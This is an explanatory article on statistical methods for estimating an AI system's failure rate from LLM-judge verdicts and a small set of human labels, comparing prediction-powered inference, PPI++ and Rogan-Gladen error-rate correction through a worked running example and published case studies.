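# LLM judges with few human labels: treating the judge as a black box or modelling its errors

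## Estimating a failure rate from an LLM judge and a few human labels

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the responses of another language model. Developers use judges because human grading is expensive. To learn how often a chatbot gives wrong or unsafe answers, they can pay people to grade a few hundred responses or prompt a judge to grade a hundred thousand. But the judge makes systematic mistakes, which a larger sample does not cancel out. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Noisy but Valid* that current practice mostly treats the judge's labels as the truth anyway.

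The alternative is to have people check a small sample of the responses and use their labels to correct the judge's estimate of the failure rate. Two families of methods do this. One treats the judge as an arbitrary predictor and removes its average error. The other estimates how often the judge errs on failures and how often on acceptable responses, then uses those error rates to estimate the true failure rate from its verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found little direct comparison between the two and suspect this is because they come from separate research communities. Recent work using error models has mostly been in medicine, for instance to estimate how many people had COVID-19 from imperfect tests, while the average-error correction comes from machine learning.

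### The quantities and a running example

Every response has a label of 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is acceptable. The goal is to estimate the failure rate θ, the share of responses that humans would call failures. The flag rate p is the share that the judge calls failures. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that it flags a failure, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it flags an acceptable response. Medical writers call TPR the sensitivity and 1 − FPR the specificity. The difference TPR − FPR is Youden's J, which equals 1 for a perfect judge. It equals 0 if the judge flags failures and acceptable responses at the same rate, in which case its labels carry no information about θ.

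The data consist of a labelled set of m responses with both a human and a judge label, and a judge-only set of n responses, which is usually much larger. Both sets are drawn at random from the same pool unless stated otherwise. Human labels are assumed correct until the section on several judges and mistaken human labels. Several papers call a correct answer the "positive", which swaps the two error rates. The figures below treat a failure as the positive, and J is the same either way.

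In the running example, people have labelled 100 responses:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: failure | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Human label: acceptable | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Another 2,000 responses have only a judge label, and the judge flags 620 of them. From the human-labelled set, the estimated TPR is 16/20 = 0.80 and the estimated FPR is 12/80 = 0.15, so J = 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

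The bias of an estimate of θ is the difference between its average over many repeated samples and the true value. Its variance measures how widely it scatters around that average, and its standard error is the square root of the variance. Mean squared error (MSE) is squared bias plus variance. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Coverage is the percentage of samples in which the interval actually contains the true value.

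The simplest unbiased estimate uses only the human labels. This human-only estimate is 20/100 = 0.20, with a standard error of √(0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.04 and a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.28. That interval is too wide to distinguish a system that fails one time in eight from one that fails more than one time in four. The naive estimate is the judge's flag rate, 620/2,000 = 0.31. Its standard error is only 0.01, so its interval runs from 0.29 to 0.33 and does not overlap the human-only one.

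The judge flags 28% of the labelled set and 31% of the judge-only set. This gap is well within sampling noise, but it is weak evidence that the 100 labelled responses contain slightly fewer failures than the pool they came from. Both families of correction use the gap to adjust the estimate of θ, but in different ways.

### Why the flag rate differs from the failure rate

Flags come from two sources. A share θ of responses are failures, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of those. The remaining share 1 − θ are acceptable, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

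p = TPR·θ + FPR·(1 − θ) = FPR + J·θ.

The flag rate is therefore a straight line in the failure rate, starting at FPR and rising with slope J. Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias of the naive estimate:

p − θ = FPR·(1 − θ) − (1 − TPR)·θ.

The first term is the share of all responses that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are missed failures. For an imperfect judge, the two are equal at only one failure rate, θ = FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR). The naive estimate is too high below that rate, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low above it.

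If the running example's estimated error rates are correct, the balance point is 0.15/0.35, or about 43%. The judge would flag 15% of responses from a system that never failed. If the true failure rate were 2%, it would flag about 16%, which is about eight times the true rate. At a true rate of 20% it would flag 28%, and at 70% it would flag only about 61%.

Failures are rare in a mature product, so the judge is likely to overestimate the failure rate. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that at MagicSchool, an educational AI company that runs 21 LLM judges in production, a false positive rate as low as 1% produces enough false flags to swamp the real failures and overwhelm the analysts who review them. If one response in a thousand fails and the judge catches every failure, a 1% false positive rate produces about eleven flags per thousand responses, ten of them false.

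A judge can underestimate the failure rate even of a system that fails less than half the time. How high the failure rate must be for this to happen depends on the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable responses. Its two kinds of error cancel out at a failure rate of 25%, and it underestimates any rate above that. This balance point is lower for a more lenient judge. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, found that GPT-4o-mini accepted too many bad outputs and so overestimated success rates.

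When p differs from θ, collecting more judge labels makes the naive interval less likely to contain θ, because the interval shrinks around p. In simulations with 1,000 judge labels, Lee and colleagues found that the naive 95% interval had close to zero coverage at all but a few values of the true rate. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem on real data, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot responses a human had preferred. In the comparison of Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the naive interval from GPT-5.2's labels had almost perfect coverage, while the one from GPT-4o-mini's labels had none. GPT-5.2's errors happened to offset each other at that win rate, but an analyst could not have told from the judge labels alone which judge's errors did so.

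High agreement with humans offers little protection either. The judge in the running example agrees with the human label on 84 of 100 responses, but a judge that flagged nothing would agree on 80, with J = 0. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar numbers. In that study, eight models graded one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key can stand in for human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so marking every answer correct would have done almost as well. Correcting that judge through its estimated error rates would take four times as many human labels as having people grade GPT-5.5 directly to the same precision. Only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and graded model beat direct human grading, even though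 the comparison favoured the judges by assuming unlimited free judge labels and an ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers for measuring their errors. The study covers one kind of correction, and others may do better, but its results make the human-only estimate a serious alternative.

### What low supervision means

Papers often state the labelling budget as a percentage. Chen and colleagues, for example, simulate datasets of 2,000 responses with human labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The number of labels, here 20, 100 or 200, matters much more than the percentage. One per cent of 200,000 responses would be 2,000 human labels, which is enough for most purposes. In the running example, people have labelled just under 5% of the responses. If the judge-only set grew a hundredfold, that share would fall below 0.1%, but a well-built estimate would get no worse, and not much better. Choi and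 colleagues show for the error-rate correction that extra judge labels make the flag rate more precise, but only human labels reduce the uncertainty about the judge's errors. *The RAT*, which used a judge's labels to supplement 200 human ones, similarly concludes that with so many false positives, a large volume of judge labels cannot replace even a modest amount of human annotation.

Low supervision therefore means few human labels in absolute number, from tens to a couple of hundred, and labelled failures are usually the scarcest of these. The TPR can be estimated only from failures, so the variance of its estimate is TPR(1 − TPR) divided by the number of labelled failures. The variance of the FPR estimate is FPR(1 − FPR) divided by the number of labelled acceptable responses. In the running example, the 20 failures give the TPR estimate a standard error of 0.09, and changing one failure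 from "missed" to "flagged" would raise the estimate by five percentage points. The 80 acceptable responses give the FPR estimate a standard error of 0.04.

If the true failure rate had been 0.02, the same 100 labels would contain two failures on average. About 13% of samples would contain none, making it impossible to estimate the TPR from the data. Feng and colleagues measured how much estimates of the judge's error rates varied by drawing between 25 and 100 human labels from a dataset of toxic comments a thousand times. The estimates were right on average, and their spread shrank with the square root of the number of labels, so it is about twice as large with 25 labels as with 100. Feng and colleagues add that the normal approximations behind their test may lose precision when failures are rare.

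From roughly 40 labelled comparisons, Chen and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.2 preferred Claude in 82% of the cases where humans did and in 36% of the cases where humans preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro. With those rates and the true win rate of 0.496, the formula above predicts that the judge would prefer Claude 59% of the time, a bias of nine points. Yet the naive interval had almost perfect coverage for this pairing, so the real bias must have been small. The most likely explanation is that 40 labels were too few to measure the judge's errors well.

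Rare failures also hurt methods that never estimate a TPR. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of labelled runs needed for a fixed relative precision grows inversely with the failure rate. In the running example, the standard error of the human-only estimate is one fifth of the estimate. Matching that relative precision at a failure rate of 0.02 would take about 1,225 labels. The paper also cites a safety evaluation that found no instances of the misbehaviour it tested for in 2,800 runs. By the usual 95% bound, that result is compatible with any rate from zero to about one in 930, and it cannot show whether a change to the model made the behaviour rarer.

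### Correcting the average or modelling the errors

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) treats the predictor as a black box. It measures the predictor's average error on the labelled items and subtracts that error from the estimate based on predictions alone. Without this correction, treating predictions as measurements can bias the conclusions, while using only the measurements is valid but wastes the predictions. The method makes no assumptions about the algorithm that supplied the predictions, so it needs no separate analysis for each new algorithm, and better predictions yield shorter intervals. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) write that they "truly treat f as an unknown black box", where f is the predictor, and add a weight that returns the method to the human-only estimate when the predictions are poor. For LLM judges, *Statistically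 Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proposes accepting that judges are biased and correcting the bias statistically, instead of trying to perfect the judge through prompt engineering, fine-tuning or debate among models.

Those who model the judge's errors think the black-box approach discards useful information. Feng and colleagues, who want to certify that a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold, present their method as a "diagnostic tool" rather than a "black-box estimator", because explicit values of TPR and FPR help a developer choose a judge and plan how many labels to collect. Lee and colleagues invert the equation for p to recover θ. They mainly argue that if the same judge with the same prompt keeps the same TPR and FPR while the share of failures changes over time, a correction based on those two rates remains valid, whereas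 one based on the average error does not. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, object that black-box methods can't use structured knowledge about a judge's reliability and can have high variance when human labels are scarce. They estimate θ, TPR and FPR together and restrict those last two rates to plausible ranges, accepting a little bias in return for less variance. Feng and colleagues concede that their approach loses some statistical power, and in their experiments the prediction-powered tests usually detected safe models more often.

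## The judge as a black box: prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs few assumptions about the judge. If people label a random sample of the responses, the judge's average error on that sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error on the whole pool, whatever causes the errors. An analyst can subtract this estimate without knowing, for example, that the judge might be too harsh on long answers or too lenient on answers written in its own style. This is the method's main attraction for LLM judges, whose mistakes are hard to describe and can change with the wording of a prompt.

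### Subtracting the average error

Let h be the human label of a response and v the judge's verdict, both 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A bar denotes an average and a subscript the set, so v̄ₙ is the judge's flag rate on the judge-only set, v̄ₘ is its flag rate on the labelled set, and h̄ₘ is the human-only estimate. For a mean, Angelopoulos and colleagues define

PPI = v̄ₙ − (v̄ₘ − h̄ₘ).

In the running example, the judge flags 28% of the labelled responses and people call 20% of them failures, so the judge's average error is 0.08. Subtracting that from the flag rate on the judge-only set gives an estimated failure rate of 0.31 − 0.08 = 0.23.

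The proof that PPI is unbiased takes two lines. Because both sets are random samples from the same pool,

E[v̄ₙ] = p and E[v̄ₘ − h̄ₘ] = p − θ,

so E[PPI] = p − (p − θ) = θ.

Neither line uses TPR or FPR, and the result holds exactly for any m and n. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a large-sample approximation.

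How much less precise depends on the variance. The two sets are independent, so their variances add:

Var(PPI) = p(1 − p)/n + Var(v − h)/m.

With thousands of judge labels, the first term is tiny. The second is the variance of the judge's errors divided by the number of human labels. For yes-or-no labels, that variance equals the rate at which the judge and human disagree, minus the square of the average error. The judge and human disagree on 16 of the 100 labelled responses, so Var(v − h) = 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.1536, and the standard error is √(0.2139/2,000 + 0.1536/100) ≈ 0.041. The human-only estimate has a standard error of 0.040, so adding the 2,000 judge labels does not improve precision.

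*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for PPI to do better than human labels alone. When the labelled set is a small share of the data, the variance of the verdicts must be less than twice their covariance with the human labels. The running example barely meets this condition, with a variance of 0.202 against a doubled covariance of 0.208. A judge that flagged half of all responses at random would fail it by a wide margin. PPI would still be unbiased, but its standard error would rise to 0.065.

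Rare failures make the condition much harder to meet. Suppose the judge kept its TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.15 but only 2% of responses failed. It would then disagree with people on about 15% of responses, and nearly all of these disagreements would be false alarms. With the same 100 human labels, PPI would have a standard error of about 0.037, more than twice the human-only estimate's 0.014.

### PPI++: choosing how much to trust the judge

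We can also write the same estimate as h̄ₘ + (v̄ₙ − v̄ₘ), which is the human-only estimate of 0.20 plus the three-point gap between the judge's two flag rates. PPI adds the whole gap, as if every extra flag were an extra failure, although many of this judge's flags are false alarms.

PPI++ adds only a fraction λ of the gap:

PPI++ = h̄ₘ + λ(v̄ₙ − v̄ₘ).

Setting λ = 0 gives the human-only estimate and λ = 1 gives PPI. The gap is zero on average over repeated samples, so any λ chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The choice affects only the variance, which is

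θ(1 − θ)/m − 2λC/m + λ²p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n),

where C is the covariance between human label and verdict. This is a quadratic in λ, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = C / [(1 + m/n) p(1 − p)].

For yes-or-no labels, the covariance C in the numerator of the best weight equals θ(1 − θ)J. A useless judge has J = 0, so it gets no weight and the estimate reduces to the human-only one. A judge that flagged acceptable responses at a higher rate than failures would have a negative J and so a negative weight, and its verdicts would still help. In the example with a 2% failure rate, λ* is about 0.09 and the standard error is 0.0136, which is much lower than PPI's but only 3% below the human-only figure.

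The quadratic also explains why PPI gained nothing in the running example. The variance rises equally fast on either side of λ*, so PPI beats the human-only estimate only if λ* is closer to 1 than to 0. From the labelled set, C = 0.16 − 0.20 × 0.28 = 0.104, and the variance of the verdicts is 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.2016. The estimated weight is therefore 0.104/(1.05 × 0.2016) ≈ 0.49, just short of one half. Using it gives 0.20 + 0.49 × 0.03 ≈ 0.215, with a standard error of 0.033. (In their own formula for λ, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate the variance of the verdicts from both sets together. That gives a weight of 0.46, an estimate of 0.214 and the same standard error.)

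| Estimate | Value | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.31 | 0.010 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Human-only | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| PPI | 0.23 | 0.041 | 0.15 to 0.31 |
| PPI++ | 0.215 | 0.033 | 0.15 to 0.28 |

Without the judge, people would have to label about 147 responses instead of 100 to reach a standard error of 0.033, so the judge saves about 47 human labels here. Even unlimited judge labels would only lower the standard error from 0.0330 to 0.0326. The best achievable variance is the human-only variance multiplied by 1 − ρ²/(1 + m/n), where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. With ρ = 0.58, as here, at least about two thirds of the human-only variance remains, however many responses the judge grades.

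In the PPI++ paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the weight on simulated data. They drew outcomes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and made predictions by adding noise with standard deviation 0.1, 1 or 2. PPI++ behaved like PPI when the noise was low and like the human-only estimate when it was high. At the middle level it clearly beat both. The formula for λ* predicts this pattern. When the noise has standard deviation 1, the best weight is about one half, so PPI and the human-only estimate are equally precise and mixing them gives the largest improvement over the better of the two.

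The results are worse with real judges. In their test on human preferences between chatbots, Chen and colleagues used human labels for a tenth of each dataset, or 41 to 49 comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and both methods had roughly the intended coverage or more. However, the textbook human-only interval for that many labels and those win rates is only about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. Tuning λ removed most of the extra width that PPI added, but it's doubtful that these judges improved on the human labels at all. Most of them had a Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46, so in theory they should help little. The analyst must also estimate λ from the same few labels, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lose more precision than the judge adds, as the section on very small samples explains.

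### Replacing each verdict with an expected human label

We can also calculate the PPI++ estimate from the human failure rate for each verdict. In the labelled set, people called 16 of the 28 flagged responses failures (0.571) and 4 of the 72 passed ones (0.056). Across all 2,100 responses, the judge flagged 648 and passed 1,452. At those rates, we would expect 648 × 0.571 + 1,452 × 0.056 ≈ 451 failures. Dividing by 2,100 gives the PPI++ estimate of 0.215.

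In general, let μ(v) be the expected human label given the verdict v. The regression estimator averages the estimated μ(v) over every response, then adds the average of h − μ(v) over the labelled ones to correct for errors in the estimated μ. In the running example this correction is zero, because each of the two values of μ is the average human label among the labelled responses with that verdict. The correction matters when μ is a smooth curve or comes from another source.

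The three methods differ only in what they use for μ. Chen and colleagues point out that PPI uses the verdict itself, counting a flag as one failure and a pass as none. PPI++ treats the expected label as a linear function of the verdict. This assumption loses nothing here because there are only two possible verdicts, and a straight line can pass through both values of μ. The best weight for PPI++ is the difference between those values, 0.571 − 0.056 = 0.516, multiplied by n/(m + n), which again gives 0.49.

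This estimator is also the best available in large samples. Statisticians describe how much each observation moves an estimate with an influence function, and the one with the smallest variance is the efficient influence function. Here it is

μ(v) − θ + (R/π)(h − μ(v)),

where R is 1 for a labelled response and 0 otherwise, and π is the share of responses that people label. An estimator that follows this function has the lowest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach from these human labels and verdicts without further assumptions. The regression estimator does so, and so do optimally weighted PPI++ and, for yes-or-no labels, joint maximum likelihood, which a later section compares with them. PPI does so only if the expected human label equals the verdict, which for a yes-or-no judge means that it never errs.

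Chen and colleagues note that μ could depend on features of the response, such as its difficulty, as well as on the verdict, if the judge errs more on some kinds of response than on others. The correction step would still remove the average error of a poor regression, but a hundred labels provide little data for learning a complicated one.

### Graded scores

The black-box approach has its clearest advantage when the labels are scores. If people and the judge both rate responses from 1 to 5, the PPI formula and its proof stay the same, with average scores in place of rates. An error-rate model requires estimating the chance of each judge score given each human score, which means 20 free probabilities instead of two. If the human score is continuous, Chen and colleagues find no direct counterpart of the error-rate estimators without an added assumption about how the two scores are related.

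PPI works for quantities other than averages. To estimate a median, for example, Angelopoulos and colleagues take the share of judge scores below each candidate value and correct it by the difference between the human and judge shares in the labelled set. A developer who cares about the worst tenth of responses could use the same procedure to estimate the tenth percentile.

With more than two possible scores, however, a straight line may not fit, and PPI++ can lose precision. Chen and colleagues tested this with 2,000 simulated responses in three equally likely classes. The judge always identified the class correctly and reported it as 1, 2 or 3. The true scores were continuous, with class averages of 1, 2 and a third value that was varied from 3 to 9. When the third average was 3, the judge's scale matched the true one and all the corrections were equally precise. As it rose, every correction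 kept its coverage, but PPI gave the widest intervals, followed by PPI++. Methods that estimated a separate average for each class or fitted a flexible curve gave the narrowest intervals.

If the third class averages 9 and judge labels are unlimited, the design implies a variance per human label of about 13.7 for the human-only estimate, 9 for PPI, 3 for PPI++ and 1 for the regression with a separate average per class. A judge that sorts responses perfectly but uses the scale differently from people is therefore very useful to the regression estimator but of limited use to PPI. This situation may be common, since Chen and colleagues note that LLM judges tend to avoid extreme categories.

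### Older versions of the same estimator

Survey statisticians have used these formulas since the 1970s. A statistical office may hold tax records for every household but interview only a few thousand. It can predict each household's spending from the records, average the predictions, and correct that average using the average error among the households interviewed. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that PPI for a mean is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and that PPI++ corresponds to the generalised regression estimator, with λ as the regression slope. Mozer argues that the PPI literature has not fully acknowledged this. Angelopoulos and colleagues did say in their original paper that their estimator of a mean is the difference estimator, but Mozer is right that later work has made little use of the related survey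 tools.

*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) explains the two versions in terms of regression. Both fit a line from predictions to human labels, but PPI fixes the slope at 1 and estimates only the intercept, while PPI++ estimates both the slope and the intercept.

Survey statisticians usually estimate a different quantity from the one in PPI papers. They treat the pool as fixed, so the only randomness is in which items people label. In the running example, they would estimate the failure rate of those particular 2,100 responses, which is what a developer auditing last month's logs needs. Because the judge has graded all of them, its flag rate on the pool has no sampling error, and the standard error of PPI falls from 0.041 to 0.038. PPI papers usually estimate the rate in the larger population from which the responses came, such as all the conversations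 that a chatbot might have. That rate is more relevant to a developer predicting next month's failures. The two standard errors are close when people label a small share of a large pool.

Prediction-powered inference also descends from missing-data statistics. In that framing, every response has a human label in principle, but the labels of the judge-only set are missing. The standard remedy, augmented inverse propensity weighting, predicts the missing labels and then corrects the predictions with the observed ones, weighting each observed case by one over its probability of being observed. In the PPI++ paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that using a black-box predictor in this formula gives PPI++ with λ = 1/(1 + m/n), or 0.95 in the running example. Song and colleagues trace the efficient version to work by Robins and others in 1994.

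Mani and colleagues add that in 2018 Chaganty and others proposed a method largely identical to PPI++ for means. The main new contributions are therefore the extension to many kinds of estimate, the software, and the use of large pretrained models as predictors. The age of the formulas is an advantage, because statisticians have had fifty years to study how they behave.

### Ranking metrics for a search engine

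*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) applied PPI++ to search results at Amazon. Its metric, Precision@K, is the share of the top K results for a query that are relevant. People and the judge label individual results, but the metric is calculated for each query, so the query has to be the unit of analysis. If 100 queries have four labelled results each, the sample size is 100, not 400.

The judge gives a probability that each result is relevant, and Divekar and Majumder convert these probabilities into an expected precision for the query. In principle this means summing over every pattern of relevant and irrelevant products in a catalogue of millions. They reduce this to the 2ᴷ patterns among the top K results by assuming that the results are relevant independently of one another. Precision@K doesn't need even this smaller sum, because the expected value of an average is the average of the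 expected values. The answer is always the mean of the K probabilities, whether or not the results are independent. The follow-up paper, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, lists the independence assumption as a limitation, but it would matter only for metrics that are not simple averages, such as whether a query returned at least one relevant result.

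The first test used ESCI, a public dataset of difficult shopping queries with human relevance labels. With 30 labelled queries, the human-only estimate of Precision@4 had a standard error of 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50 for $946, and using the smaller Claude 3 Haiku instead reduced it to 3.86 for $79. Labelling about 18 more queries by hand would have reduced the error as much as Sonnet did.

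These figures are rough. Another table in the same paper gives a standard error of 4.45 for Sonnet with 60,000 judged queries, which would mean no gain, and lower values of 3.67 with 3,000 queries and 3.45 with 300. In theory, extra judged queries cannot make the estimate less precise, so the rise is probably noise or a mistake. Divekar and Majumder plotted their results from only 50 random draws of the labelled set, too few to measure a standard error to better than about 10%. They conclude that judging more than about 100 times as many queries as people label is a waste of money, which agrees with the variance formula.

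The second test involved a real decision for an Amazon shopping app in India, which received many queries that mixed Hindi and English. The team had two prompts for rewriting these queries. The first translated and corrected them, while the second also preserved Indian terms such as "kurti". For each prompt, and for the existing search engine, the team combined human labels on 100 queries with Sonnet's judgments of 8,400 others, using λ = 0.95. The human labelling took two hours.

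Under a strict definition of relevance, the PPI++ estimates of Precision@4 were 60.3% for the first prompt, 59.4% for the second and 55.3% for the existing engine. The published percentages include a random offset to protect commercial data. In a live experiment, the first prompt then raised daily sales by 4.07% and the second by 1.74%.

This is weaker evidence for the method than Divekar and Majumder suggest, because the 100 human labels alone produced the same ranking (65.7%, 63.6% and 61.1%). The paper reports six comparisons between the two prompts, covering the top one, two and four results under a strict and a loose definition of relevance. The first prompt scored higher in all six with the human labels alone, but in only three with PPI++. Most of the gaps were under one percentage point, so neither method could reliably separate the two prompts. Both methods correctly showed that rewriting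 queries was better than leaving them alone, but so did the uncorrected judge.

### What the method depends on

PPI's validity depends on how people choose the responses to label. Suppose a team saves effort by having people check only flagged responses. In the running example, 12 of every 28 flags are false alarms, so the judge's average error among flagged responses is 0.43. PPI would then give 0.31 − 0.43 = −0.12, a negative failure rate.

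The team can oversample flagged responses if it sets the chance of labelling each response and keeps every chance above zero. Weighting each human label by one over that chance then makes the estimate unbiased again. A later section covers these designs. Selection that nobody controls is more dangerous, for instance when annotators skip responses they find hard to grade. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of being labelled depends on the missing label itself, every method they tested gives biased estimates, including the human-only one. Random labelling is therefore needed with or without PPI.

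Mozer recommends routine checks from survey statistics, such as comparing the predictions in the labelled set with those in the full pool. In the running example the flag rates differ by 0.03, which is less than the standard error of about 0.047 expected from chance alone, so there is no sign that the labelled set is unrepresentative. A gap of 0.15 would be a reason to find out how the team picked the labelled responses. The check cannot detect selection that leaves the flag rate unchanged.

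The proof also assumes that the judge was fixed before the human labels were used to correct it. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 100 labelled responses, its errors will be smaller on those responses than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues show this with a model that predicts house prices from satellite images. When they trained it on the same houses they used for the correction, the intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. The simplest remedy is to tune the judge on separate labels. Another is to split the labels into groups and compute each group's correction with a judge tuned only on the other groups. Divekar and Majumder adjusted their judge's probabilities using the same labelled queries that corrected its average error, so the exact proof does not cover their estimates, and with 30 queries the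 effect may not be negligible.

Finally, the labelled and judge-only sets must come from the same population, and the same judge must grade both. Mozer warns that providers often update their models without notice, so a team that graded the labelled set in March and the rest in June may have used two different judges. Bias can also arise when a team compares two systems but measures the judge's average error on both together. If the judge is more lenient towards one system, the estimated difference between the systems is wrong by exactly the difference in the judge's average errors, however many human labels the team collects. Measuring the error separately for each system removes this bias, but each correction then uses only some of the human labels.

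## The judge as an imperfect test: modelling its error rates

Different judges can have the same average error of 0.08. In 100 labelled responses, the judge in the running example raises 12 false alarms and misses 4 of the 20 failures. The average error would be the same for a judge with 8 false alarms and no misses, or for one with 20 false alarms and 12 misses. PPI subtracts 0.08 in all three cases, which removes the bias. But the three judges catch 80%, 100% and 40% of failures, which matters to a developer who plans to rely on one of them.

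The error-rate approach needs more assumptions than PPI, and in return it describes how the judge fails.

### What the two rates tell a developer

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check AI agents handling transactions, shows why the TPR matters. The judge caught only about a fifth of the defects. If a judge like that flags one response in ten, the true defect rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact error rates. This range is rough because the study measured the TPR on patterns of defects but the flag rate on single turns of conversation. In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing, and in that case no correction can recover the defect rate, because there would be zero flags whether the system had no defects or the judge could not detect them.

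The two rates also help in choosing a judge. Agreement with humans is a poor guide because it depends on how common failures are, whereas Youden's J, which combines the two rates, does not. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) agrees with Collot and others that J is the right measure for selecting a judge, and recommends reporting it before trusting any corrected estimate.

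Developers often know something about a judge before they collect any labels, such as that a strong model catches at least 80% of failures on similar tasks. They can use this to set a limit on the TPR (explained in a later section). Prior knowledge about the average error is harder to state, because that error changes with the failure rate even if the judge stays the same. For the same reason, the two rates may carry over to new data when the average error does not (discussed in the section on reusing labels).

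### Rogan and Gladen's correction

Epidemiologists worked on this problem long before LLMs existed. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the adjustment that now carries their names. It solves the equation p = FPR + J·θ for the failure rate:

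θ = (p − FPR)/J.

In the running example, the judge flags 31% of the judge-only set. It would flag 15% even if no response failed, so failures account for the other 16 points. Each percentage point of failures raises the flag rate by only 0.65 points, because the judge misses some failures and would have flagged some of those responses even if they hadn't failed. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.16/0.65 ≈ 0.246.

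Lee and colleagues call this formula the misclassification-adjusted estimator, and Shen and colleagues list it as the noisy hypothesis testing estimator, named after the certification test described below.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues report in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that Rogan and Gladen counted a procedure as a test only if its TPR was higher than its FPR. The formula still works for a judge that is worse than chance, because the numerator and J are then both negative, and it is undefined only when J is zero.

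An example from Edwards and colleagues also shows how much the corrected estimate can depend on a few labels. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those error rates gives an estimate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the separate study. The estimate would have been 5.7% if that study had found no false positives, and about −1% if it had found two.

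A negative estimate means that the flag rate is lower than the estimated FPR, which is impossible if both are exact. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) set such estimates to zero. It used GPT-5.4 to judge which pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The judge labelled 65,704 pairs, and people checked 164. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so J was 0.84. This judge is much better than the one in the running example, but its estimated FPR of 3.2%, the flag rate at which the estimate reaches zero, is still based on only three mistakes.

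### Where the uncertainty comes from

Three estimated quantities go into the formula. If m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled failures and labelled acceptable responses, the large-sample variance is

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J².

The first term is the sampling error of the flag rate. The second comes from the FPR, which affects only the acceptable responses, so it is weighted by the square of their share, (1 − θ)². The third comes from the TPR, which affects only the failures. In the running example, these terms make up about 7%, 60% and 32% of the variance. The standard error is 0.060, and unlimited judge labels would reduce it only to 0.057.

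Dividing by J² converts the variance of the flag rate into the variance of the failure rate. With J = 0.65, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of 1.5 points in the failure rate, and the variance is 2.4 times as large. With J = 0.3, the variance would be 11 times as large. J can be lower still. When Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Fiedler estimated J at 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the judge may have been no better than chance. For the same model's answers to maths questions, the estimate was 0.40.

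Two judges with the same J can give failure-rate estimates that differ in precision. Suppose one judge catches 65% of failures and never raises a false alarm, while another catches every failure but also flags 35% of acceptable responses. Both have J = 0.65. If the true failure rate is 20%, then with 20 labelled failures, 80 labelled acceptable responses and unlimited judge labels, the standard error of the estimated rate would be 0.033 for the first judge and 0.066 for the second. When failures are uncommon, a developer who wants a precise estimate should prefer a judge with few false alarms, although one who wants to catch every failure might accept more of them.

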